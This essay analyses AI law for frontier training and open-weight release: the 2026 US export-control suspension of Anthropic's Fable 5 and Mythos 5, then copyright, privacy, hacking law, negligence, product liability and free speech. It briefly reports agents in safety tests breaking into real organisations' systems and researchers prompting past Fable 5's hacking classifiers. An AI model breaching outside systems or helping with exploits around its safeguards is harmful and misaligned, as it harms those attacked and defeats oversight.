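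The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory power to demand a model for testing or stop its release, so it depends on the developer's consent.

### One release in four countries

Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, uses it internally for six months, and then publishes the weights for anyone to download. It offers no other service. The table shows what each country's AI rules would require of the company if it were based there. For China, the table also covers the new export rules.

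| Country | Training and internal use | Publishing the weights | Kind of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No duties under the Interim Measures | Must register first; would need an automatic licence under the proposed rules | Express exclusion of research and internal use |
| South Korea | Probably no safety duties | Safety duties probably apply if the model meets the risk criteria | Threshold |
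| Japan | Duty to cooperate, without penalties | The same | Declared restraint |
| United Kingdom | No AI statute | No AI statute | Absence of a statute |

China's express exclusion is the strongest evidence that rule-makers chose not to regulate training. A developer that stays within the exclusion has strong permission under the Interim Measures. The exclusion cannot support an argument that China chose not to regulate open-weight release, because the October rules now deal with release across borders.

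South Korea does not impose its safety duties for large systems on models below 10^26 FLOP, so any gap there is axiological, meaning that the law gives an answer but a bad one. A company that never offers its model is free for a different reason, which is that it does not meet the definition of an operator. A future decree or court decision might interpret that definition more broadly.

Japan has held back from regulating both training and release, which gives courts good reason not to invent duties under the Act. This permission is weak, though, because the Act grants no right to publish and leaves the government free to propose penalties after a review.

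Developers in the United Kingdom have the fewest duties, but also the least evidence that their duties will stay few. Parliament has enacted no exclusion or threshold, so a court has no text from which to infer that Parliament wanted to leave training or release unregulated.

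## Can export control law stop a release that no AI statute covers?

In June 2026, no AI statute in the United States or Britain let an official stop the release of a frontier model. Three days after Anthropic released two new models, the Commerce Department restricted them under export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from hostile countries. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later, before any court had decided whether the law allowed the restriction.

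### From release to shutdown and back

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners that defend computer networks. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (as relayed in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). An unnamed official likewise said that Anthropic had declined to pause the release,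 and added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on the evening of Friday 12 June. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". Many of Anthropic's own employees are foreign persons, a term that excludes American citizens and permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

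Americans could lawfully have kept using both models under the letter, which did not order a shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled the models for everyone within hours.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained. A better technique might have obtained more. Anthropic did not deny that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in a statute.

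On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 still needed a licence until 30 June, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW, Lutnick linked that decision to Anthropic's promises, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. He wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them.

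### The two legal grounds

The American Action Forum notes that no American statute deals specifically with AI exports. The main general statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department applies through its Export Administration Regulations. The regulations list sensitive items and the destinations for which each needs a licence. They also cover most other items in the United States, but these usually need no licence.

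An is-informed letter immediately adds a licence requirement for one company, without public notice or comment. In August 2022, Commerce used one to stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China and Russia without a licence. It published general rules on such chips that October. Is-informed letters usually concern particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, which calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

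The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), in an analysis republished by Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the June letter.

The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which directs Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as an is-informed notice, so the form of the letter was proper. But the section applies only to technology the government has identified through a process that involves several departments and public comment. During that process, officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology and whether a control would stop it from spreading.

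Fable 5 was three days old, so the process cannot have identified it by name. In 2018, Commerce had asked for comments on whether to identify candidate technologies on a list that included neural networks, but that request did not itself identify any of them. The section provides interim controls only for technology already identified. This counts against a possible government argument that the controls exist for technology that appears too quickly for consultation, although that would be a sensible reason to have such a power.

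The required questions also make Anthropic's factual objection legally relevant. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on capabilities that adversaries cannot get elsewhere from controls on any dangerous capability. Section 4817 favours the first kind because it requires officials to consider foreign development. If the government was concerned only with what the Amazon researchers had shown, and Chinese models could already do the same, a control on Fable 5 would have achieved little.

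The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, does not require that comparison. It lets Commerce require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach, or support the work of, a military-intelligence organisation in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

### Can a country-specific rule support a worldwide order?

The government's best argument is that the rule covers where an item may end up, even if it goes elsewhere first. Suppose a customer in Toronto passes a model's answers to Chinese military hackers. Canada is not on the list, but this is the use the rule aims to prevent. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China and Russia, so a military user there would probably have had to go through another country. The same reasoning appears in the second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights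 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" before granting the exemptions.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing such a risk. It objects to the order's scope, which covered every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The rule's wording supports this objection, because a licence requirement for every transfer to every foreigner is hard to describe as one for "specific exports". Commerce could answer that it had named two products and one company, but if that were enough, a rule about a few countries' military intelligence would let it control any product worldwide.

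A narrower order could have covered the listed countries, customers with suspected links to them, and accounts that hid their location. That order would have fit the rule much better, and Anthropic might have been able to comply without cutting off everyone else.

### Is a model "technology"?

The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, among other activities. Weights are information, and nobody can run a model without them. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control. But the letter covered "models", and Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. It also says the letter did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

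Commerce would have a poor argument if it relied on the regulations' mention of "models" as one form that technology can take. Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, long before today's AI models, and it appears beside blueprints and diagrams.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless gives the government's broader case, which is that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. These points are a good reason to think Congress would want some control over models, but they do not show what customers receive when they use one.

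Export controls could also apply to a model's answers. The export list already includes some technology for developing software that breaks into computers, with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. If Fable 5 gave a customer abroad detailed instructions covered by that entry, sending them would be an export of technology under existing rules. Because most answers contain no such instructions, Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all access would have to rest on a finding that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute.

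### Is remote access an export?

The regulations define an export as sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. The second kind is called a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an API gives users abroad access to a capability while the weights stay in the United States.

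| Act | What the foreign person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends the weights to a partner in London | The weights | Yes |
| A French engineer in San Francisco works directly with the weights | The weights | Yes, if weights are technology |
| A customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question | An answer | Doubtful for the model, possible for the answer |
| A Canadian student in Boston asks the same question | An answer | Doubtful for the model, possible if the answer contains controlled technology |

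The engineer's case means export control can affect training as well as release. A licence requirement could keep foreign researchers from working on a model before it is ready for customers. Most AI laws impose no such restriction.

It is harder for Commerce to treat a customer's use of Fable 5 as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A customer using Fable 5 sees neither its weights nor its source code.

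Commerce could reply that enough answers reveal something, because a competitor can use them for distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports.

This analogy helps the student in Boston more than the customer in Toronto, because the exclusion applies only inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is an export, but Anthropic does not send the Toronto customer a copy of its model in any form. The distillation argument would better support limiting customers who send millions of systematic questions than banning a single question.

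Commerce could argue that "export" covers more than the two acts listed in the regulations, because the 2018 Act's definition uses the word "includes" before listing the same two. But in both listed acts, the recipient gets the item itself or technology relating to it, and a court would probably expect an unlisted act to resemble them.

### Three opinions and a bill

Commerce had itself taken the narrower view of remote access in advisory opinions. In 2009 it told a company that providing computing power over the internet was a service, not an export of the computers. It applied the same approach in 2011 to cloud companies whose foreign employees managed their networks, and in 2014 to software that customers use remotely. Mayer Brown says industry has relied widely on these opinions, and they were still on the department's website in June 2026.

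These answers are strong evidence of how Commerce understood its rules, but they do not settle the matter. Commerce based each one on a single company's facts, and none concerned a model that can write attack code. The company in the 2009 answer rented out computing power on which customers ran their own programs. Anthropic's customers also benefit from what the model has learned, so Commerce could treat the two services differently.

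In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that American companies might need a licence to help train an AI model for a Chinese company, including by providing access to chips. The warning applied if they knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It relied partly on rules against Americans supporting such uses, and those rules can cover services. Export controls can therefore sometimes cover remote access. But this restriction applies only when a provider knows of a forbidden use, so it is much narrower than a licence requirement for every foreign customer.

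An agency must explain a change of position, and Commerce did not do so in June. An unexplained letter that conflicts with published opinions would be unlikely to count as the agency's "fair and considered judgment". The opinions would also have supported a fair notice defence if Commerce had tried to punish Anthropic for access the company gave before the letter. They would have helped much less with access given afterwards, because the letter told the company exactly what Commerce required.

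Opponents of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled American technology. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in June. Mayer Brown reads it as a legislative judgement that Commerce needs more authority. That reading is too strong, because a later bill is weak evidence of what the 2018 Act means. The bill is better evidence of how widely people accepted the narrower reading of the Act before June.

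Judging by the text and this record, the order was probably too broad. Commerce had a good claim to control the weights and a plausible claim to control some of the model's answers, but its claim that every use of the model by a foreigner was an export was weak.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 to build and run its platform. It sued in Washington on 23 June and, according to The Next Web (2026), asked the court to vacate the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act, IEEPA (a sanctions statute), and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act.

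Legion's challenge faced an obstacle besides the meaning of "export", because the 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on judicial review. *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to interpret statutes independently of agencies, rests on those rules. Legion might therefore have had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its statutory powers, and the Supreme Court has said that such claims rarely succeed. Under that test, a court can uphold a doubtful reading that it would not have chosen itself.

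Legion argued, among other things, that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials", which IEEPA protects from sanctions. Section 4817 incorporates this protection for controls on emerging technology, although the *Harvard Law Review* essay describes it as missing from the export regulations. The argument could therefore have undermined the first of Commerce's two grounds, but not the one based on military intelligence.

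The court never had to decide, because Legion dropped the suit after Commerce lifted the order and Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion, confirms this in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion might have been able to continue, since a government that withdraws a challenged measure usually has to show that it will not do the same again before a court dismisses the case as moot. But with access restored, Legion had little commercial reason to pay for a test case.

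### What counts as "published"

The regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is "published". Section 734.7 defines this as made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and lists posting on a public website as one way to do it.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exclusion, because it covers widely disseminated software. That seems wrong for Fable 5, because letting many people use a service does not publish the technology behind it, and none of the model's users could download it or pass it on.

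Open-weight models fit the exclusion much better, though not all of them qualify. If a company approves each download or forbids people to share the weights, Commerce could argue that the weights are not public in the required sense. A licence that limits only commercial use is less of a problem, because the exclusion concerns distribution.

Once weights qualify as published, they are no longer subject to the regulations. Section 744.22(b) covers only items that are, so Commerce could not use it to send a letter like the one in June about a model that had been on Hugging Face for a month. Such a letter would achieve little anyway. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's servers were one because every request to Fable 5 passed through them, but published weights have no equivalent.

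### How the AI Diffusion Rule treated weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the clearest example of Commerce applying export control to model weights. The rule limited exports of advanced chips to most countries and added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The rule left out published weights. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best published one, since controlling them would not have denied adversaries much. Commerce said the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

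Suppose an American company had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and its weights were more powerful than any already published. Under the rule, it would have needed a licence to send the weights privately to a company in India, but not to post them online, where anyone, including that company, could download them. Reddie's practical reason for excluding published weights is that nobody can contain them. That explains why a licence is useless for a model already online, but not why the first release shouldn't need one.

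The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay describe the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown and Reddie describe it as unenforced. Either way, Commerce is not requiring developers to get licences under 4E091. The rule still matters because it shows that when Commerce wrote a general policy on models, it chose to control weights rather than access, and not to restrict open release.

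### Does publishing weights escape control or trigger it?

The exclusion plainly covers weights that are already public. It is less clear whether it covers a first release, when a company makes unpublished weights available abroad and to the public in a single act.

Suppose a company in Seattle plans to post its model's weights on 1 October, and on 20 September Commerce sends a letter requiring a licence to export them. Commerce would argue that the weights are unpublished until the upload, so the upload itself exports controlled technology. This argument has some support in the history of the regulations, which before 2016 excluded technology that was already published or "will be published" but now exclude only what is published.

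The company has the better argument. If section 734.7 treats posting on the internet as a way to publish technology, requiring a licence for each first posting would make that provision almost useless. Commerce also knows how to write an exception. Since 2020 it has kept some files for 3D-printing guns under control even after someone posts them online, but it has made no such exception for model weights.

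This argument protects only a direct public release. If the company gives a European hosting firm an early copy on 28 September, it exports an unpublished file, and the planned publication three days later does not change that. Open-weight developers often share models with chip makers and hosting companies before launch, so Commerce could have some control over release preparations even if the release itself needs no licence.

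Even without an AI statute, Commerce could also amend the exclusion so that it does not apply to model weights, as it did for gun files. This would raise serious free speech objections, but they would be based on constitutional law, not on the lack of an AI statute.

### Relying on silence, and acting on an untested reading

No federal AI statute prohibited Anthropic from releasing Fable 5, but none gave it a right to do so. Export control law let officials challenge the release overnight with a letter from Lutnick to a single company. The lack of an AI statute gave Anthropic no defence against that letter, but it also could not broaden the meaning of "export" in Commerce's favour.

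Before release, a developer can reduce this risk by asking Commerce to classify its weights or give an opinion on remote access, although the answer may be unwelcome. It can also build a way to restrict access by country or nationality. If Anthropic had been able to restrict access this way in June, the order would still have cut off foreign users, but Legion's American staff could have kept working.

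The order took effect without Commerce having to prove that its reading of the law was right. Wilful breaches of export control law can bring fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years. Few companies would risk those penalties to find out whether an API call is an export. Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated relief, so Commerce secured promises about future models that no AI statute required.

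On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. The voluntary testing scheme may explain its cooperation better than fear of a similar letter, but after 12 June a request from Washington carried an obvious threat. Hoefer warns that individual enforcement decisions can add up to a policy that nobody has debated or formally adopted.

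Officials should arguably be able to act on an untested reading of the law in an emergency. Hoefer points out that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. This argument is much stronger for open weights than for a model offered through an API. Anthropic still controlled Fable 5 after its release, which gave Commerce more room to begin with a narrow order and explain it. Commerce would have only until 1 October to act on the Seattle company's weights.

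## Which other general laws already apply to training and open release?

Export control law let the Commerce Department act against Anthropic overnight. Under most other general laws, someone with a grievance, such as an author, a hacked company or an injured patient, has to prove a case against the developer. Copyright, data protection and computer misuse law mostly concern how a company trains and tests its model, while negligence and product liability concern what happens after release. The First Amendment may also limit what US officials can do about published weights.

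### Copyright in the works a developer copies

Copyright applies to training because a developer copies works when assembling its data and again during the training run. An owner who sues must prove that the copyright is valid and that the developer copied the work. Developers rarely deny the copying, so the dispute is usually about whether an exception applies. In the United States the main exception is fair use, which the developer must prove. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

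| Case | What the developer copied | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, trial court, June 2025 | Books, some bought and scanned, some downloaded from pirate sites | Training was fair use, but the judge did not excuse the pirated copies |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, trial court, June 2025 | Books by thirteen authors | Fair use, because the authors had no meaningful evidence that the model would flood the market for their books |
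| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, appeals court, September 2026 | 2,243 editors' summaries of points of law | Not fair use, because the tool competed with the owner's own research service |

The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic settled the claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. A developer can therefore win the claim over training and still pay heavily for how it got the books. The judge in *Kadrey* warned that training on books without permission will often be illegal.

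*Ross* is the only one of the three rulings from an appeals court. After Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, Ross trained its search tool on material that a contractor built from the summaries, though it could have used the judicial opinions themselves for free. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court's response: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." In a footnote, the court distinguished generative models because Ross's tool could not produce original text. A frontier developer can rely on that footnote when arguing about the purpose of its use. But the court also counted harm to a growing market for licensing the summaries as training data, and copyright owners will make the same claim against generative models.

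Counting lost licence fees as harm risks circularity, because a developer needs a licence only if training is not fair use. Both sides have argued this point before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Sag (2026) argues that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. The Copyright Alliance (2026) replies that robust licensing markets for training already exist. Actual deals make the harm less hypothetical, although Sag answers that some of them pay for access or avoid a lawsuit. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the judge accepted 56 such outside briefs on 6 November but had not yet ruled.

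Open release could weaken a fair use defence. In *Bartz*, the judge noted that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to stop infringing text from reaching them. Downloaded weights don't include that kind of filter. *Kadrey* is a better precedent for open-weight developers because it concerned Llama, and experts could not make the model reproduce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book.

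European Union law has an exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis if the developer has lawful access to the work and the owner has not opted out in an appropriate form. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court of Justice, considered this exception in *Like Company v Google*, the Court's first case on generative AI. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, a Reuters report by Landauro and Foo (2026), quotes him as saying that the exception "freely permitted" training. But according to *AI And Copyright* (2026), a note by the law firm Hannes Snellman, he advised the Court not to answer the questions on training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He also said that the conditions on access and opt-outs still apply, and that training might not qualify for the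 exception in exceptional cases. His opinion does not bind the Court.

### Are the weights themselves a copy?

In November 2025, two European courts ruled within a week of each other on whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data, and they reached different conclusions. The High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator's weights did not store Getty's photographs, so the model was not an "infringing copy". A Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, that the weights therefore contained copies, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover them. The rulings differ partly because simple prompts had produced the lyrics almost word for word in the Munich case. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has taken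 its case to the Court of Appeal.

Whether a model's weights contain copies of training works matters more for open release than for an API. If the weights contain a copy of a song, each upload distributes the song, and the developer cannot retrieve it. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a filter added later does not undo the original copying. They are right that infringement is complete when the copying happens. But they assume that training without permission infringes, and if a court finds fair use, there is no infringement to cure.

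Copyright is also territorial, so a claim about training can fail before a court considers any exception. Getty dropped its British claim about training because Stability's witnesses testified that all the training took place on servers outside the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* adds that Stability's limited records made it hard for Getty to establish what had happened and where.

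### Personal data in training and in weights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers training when the data includes information about identifiable people, as scraped web pages usually do. The developer needs a legal basis and must be able to show that it complies. Most developers claim a "legitimate interest", which is valid only if the processing is necessary for a lawful aim and people's rights don't outweigh that aim. In May 2025 a Cologne court accepted this basis when it refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts.

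Regulators disagree about whether the GDPR still applies to the finished weights. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model contains no personal data because it stores fragments of words and the relations between them. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said it would treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting training data about a person, directly or by prompting, is insignificant, taking into account any means reasonably likely to be used. The Board's test fits the evidence better, because researchers have extracted real names and telephone numbers from language models.

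Under this test, publishing a model's weights can change their legal status. A few employees with restricted access may have no realistic way to extract personal data from the weights, while thousands of downloaders can try every known technique for as long as they like. If the weights contain personal data, a person may have a right to have it erased. Article 17 of the GDPR requires a company that has made such data public to take reasonable steps to tell others processing it about the request. An open-weight developer does not know who they are, so it might be able to do little more than post a notice and a corrected version.

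If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to their release, although a regulator can still punish unlawful processing during training. The United States has no equivalent general statute, but the Federal Trade Commission has used its power over deceptive practices to order the deletion of models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models trained on its users' pictures. A similar order against an open-weight developer would not remove the copies others had already downloaded.

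### When a model under test enters another company's computers

The main American statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, and other provisions cover damage. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person know the access is unauthorised. Neither statute mentions AI, but both could apply to a training run or a safety test in which a model breaks into an outside system.

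A prosecutor may well be able to prove the access from server logs, but intent is much harder to prove. A model is not a legal person, so the prosecutor has to show what people at the company intended or knew. Anthropic's staff thought they were running a simulation when the company's models breached three real organisations, so they did not intend to enter anyone's systems. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face only after its agents had carried it out.

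A prosecutor might argue that the company should answer for its AI agents as it does for its employees. American law attributes an employee's conduct and state of mind to a company, but to treat an AI agent the same way, a court would have to accept that software can have a state of mind. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 contract case about trading software, Singapore's highest court looked instead at what the programmer knew. That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but the people who trained an AI agent may not have thought about the particular break-in. The rule of lenity also discourages American courts from stretching a criminal statute to cover such a case.

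Staff who see an agent breaking in and let it continue are in a much worse legal position, because they know what the company's system is doing. The victim can also sue the company for negligently failing to isolate the test, a claim that does not require intent. Because the company built the test environment and ran the agents, no unknown third party stands between its mistake and the damage, as one usually does when someone is harmed by downloaded weights.

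### Negligence after the weights are public

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation, and a kind of harm the law compensates. American courts generally expect people not to create foreseeable risks of physical injury, but they hesitate to hold one person liable for another's crimes. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. Too many parties stood between the maker and the shooter, and the plaintiffs had not shown that more careful marketing would have prevented their injuries. An open-weight developer can make a similar argument, but it has no statutory protection comparable to the 2005 law in which Congress shielded gun makers from most such lawsuits.

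Another defence, described by Nobel and colleagues, is that a developer with no control over later use is not the legally responsible cause of the harm. The well-established answer, found in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, is that a third party's wrongdoing does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that wrongdoing is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer whose own tests show that people can cheaply remove the safeguards and use the model for attacks will struggle to call those attacks unforeseeable. Nobel and colleagues worry that plaintiffs' use of such test results gives developers a reason to keep their internal safety evaluations closed. But an American court can order a company to hand over its records, and a plaintiff can also argue that publishing a powerful model without testing it is careless.

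On breach, the developer can argue that nobody knows how to build a safeguard that a person with the weights cannot remove. The plaintiff can accept this and say that the developer should have kept the weights private. A court may then compare the cost of that precaution with the harm it would have prevented. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote the comparison as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if:

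B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If withholding the weights would cost $20 million in lost benefits and misuse would cause $1 billion of harm, releasing them is careless if the probability of that harm is 5 per cent (an expected loss of $50 million) but not if it is 1 per cent ($10 million). Nobody can currently estimate that probability precisely enough to tell these cases apart, and opposing experts would give very different figures.

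Causation is often even harder to prove. The victim has to identify the model the attacker used, though the only evidence may be on the attacker's own machine, and then show that the attack would have failed without that model. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court divided liability among drug manufacturers by market share because the injured women could not tell which company had made the drug that harmed them. Those companies had all sold the same drug, but models differ in what they can do, so a model's share of downloads is a poor measure of its share of the harm.

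### Weights as a defective product

Under American product liability law, a victim can sometimes recover damages without proving carelessness if a product was defective when it left the manufacturer and the defect caused the injury. Courts have not settled whether model weights are a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product but suggested that software might be different. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product claims against Character Technologies over a chatbot app that she blamed for her son's suicide. However, a finished consumer app resembles an ordinary product more than a file of weights does.

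The developer has a further defence if someone else altered the model after release. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker hurt his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, although it knew how the factory used the machine. In 1998 the same court added that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about foreseeable alterations. Such a warning can help a worker who does not know that a guard is missing, but it would not stop someone from deliberately removing a model's safeguards.

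The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more favourable to victims. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove fault. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causation, a court can presume either one once the victim shows that it is likely. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

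The Directive excludes free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, charging a price is a sign of commercial supply, and so is taking personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The recitals do not address whether a company acts commercially when it gives weights away to attract customers for other services. If a company builds non-commercial open-source software into a product it sells, someone harmed by the product can sue that company but not the software's original developer.

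Even a commercial developer has two good arguments under the Directive. The first is that weights alone are not an AI system, because somebody has to add software before anyone can use them. This argument is weaker if the developer also publishes the code to run the model. The second is that the defect did not exist when the developer released the model, because someone else created it later. The victim would have to reply that safeguards anyone can easily remove were defective from the beginning.

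### A stranger, a clinic and a patient

Suppose a Californian company lawfully trains a model and publishes the weights in January 2027. The company's tests had shown that the model could break into hospital software, and that a skilled person could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A stranger removes the safeguards and uses the altered model to shut down a clinic's computers. The clinic loses $3 million in income, and a patient suffers lasting injury because her treatment is delayed. The police never identify the stranger.

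The company's licence prohibited such attacks, but this does not help either victim. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that even the company could enforce its terms, because weights are probably not copyrightable and a contract binds only those who agree to it. That limit on contracts also weakens any defence based on the licence's disclaimer of liability, because the clinic and the patient never downloaded the model or accepted its terms.

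The clinic's claim will probably fail because, under the economic loss rule, American negligence law generally gives no compensation for purely financial harm. The clinic could argue that the attack destroyed its data and that data is property, but it might then recover only the cost of restoring files and not the lost income.

That rule does not bar the patient's claim, because she suffered bodily injury. The company's tests are good evidence that it could foresee the attack, and if it could, the stranger's crime may not excuse it. She still has to prove causation. If investigators find the altered weights on a server the stranger rented, she can identify the model. The company will then try to show that the stranger could have carried out the same attack with another model.

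The patient's claim fails if several equally capable models were already available to download, because the stranger would probably have used one of them instead. She has a real chance of winning if this was the only open model capable of the attack. A developer therefore takes the greatest legal risk when it is the first to publish a dangerous capability, and its risk from later attacks falls as competitors publish similar models.

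If the clinic and the patient were in Germany, the clinic could not claim compensation under the Directive, which covers only natural persons. The patient would not have to prove that the company was careless. Her case would depend mainly on whether the release was commercial and whether the model was defective because its safeguards could be removed. No court appears to have decided either question for published weights.

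### Are weights protected speech?

In the United States, a developer may also argue that publishing weights is speech the First Amendment protects from government restriction. The leading cases concern earlier disputes over publishing computer code. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. *Bernstein* is weak authority, however, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its rules.

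In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form that programmers write and read, because they use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The code's function mattered in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), where a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

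Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write and discuss the algorithms, but nobody discusses billions of weights one by one. Weights therefore resemble object code, which instructs a computer and communicates nothing to a person. They cite *Bernstein* for the view that object code is not speech, but the panel expressly left that question open because the case concerned only source code.

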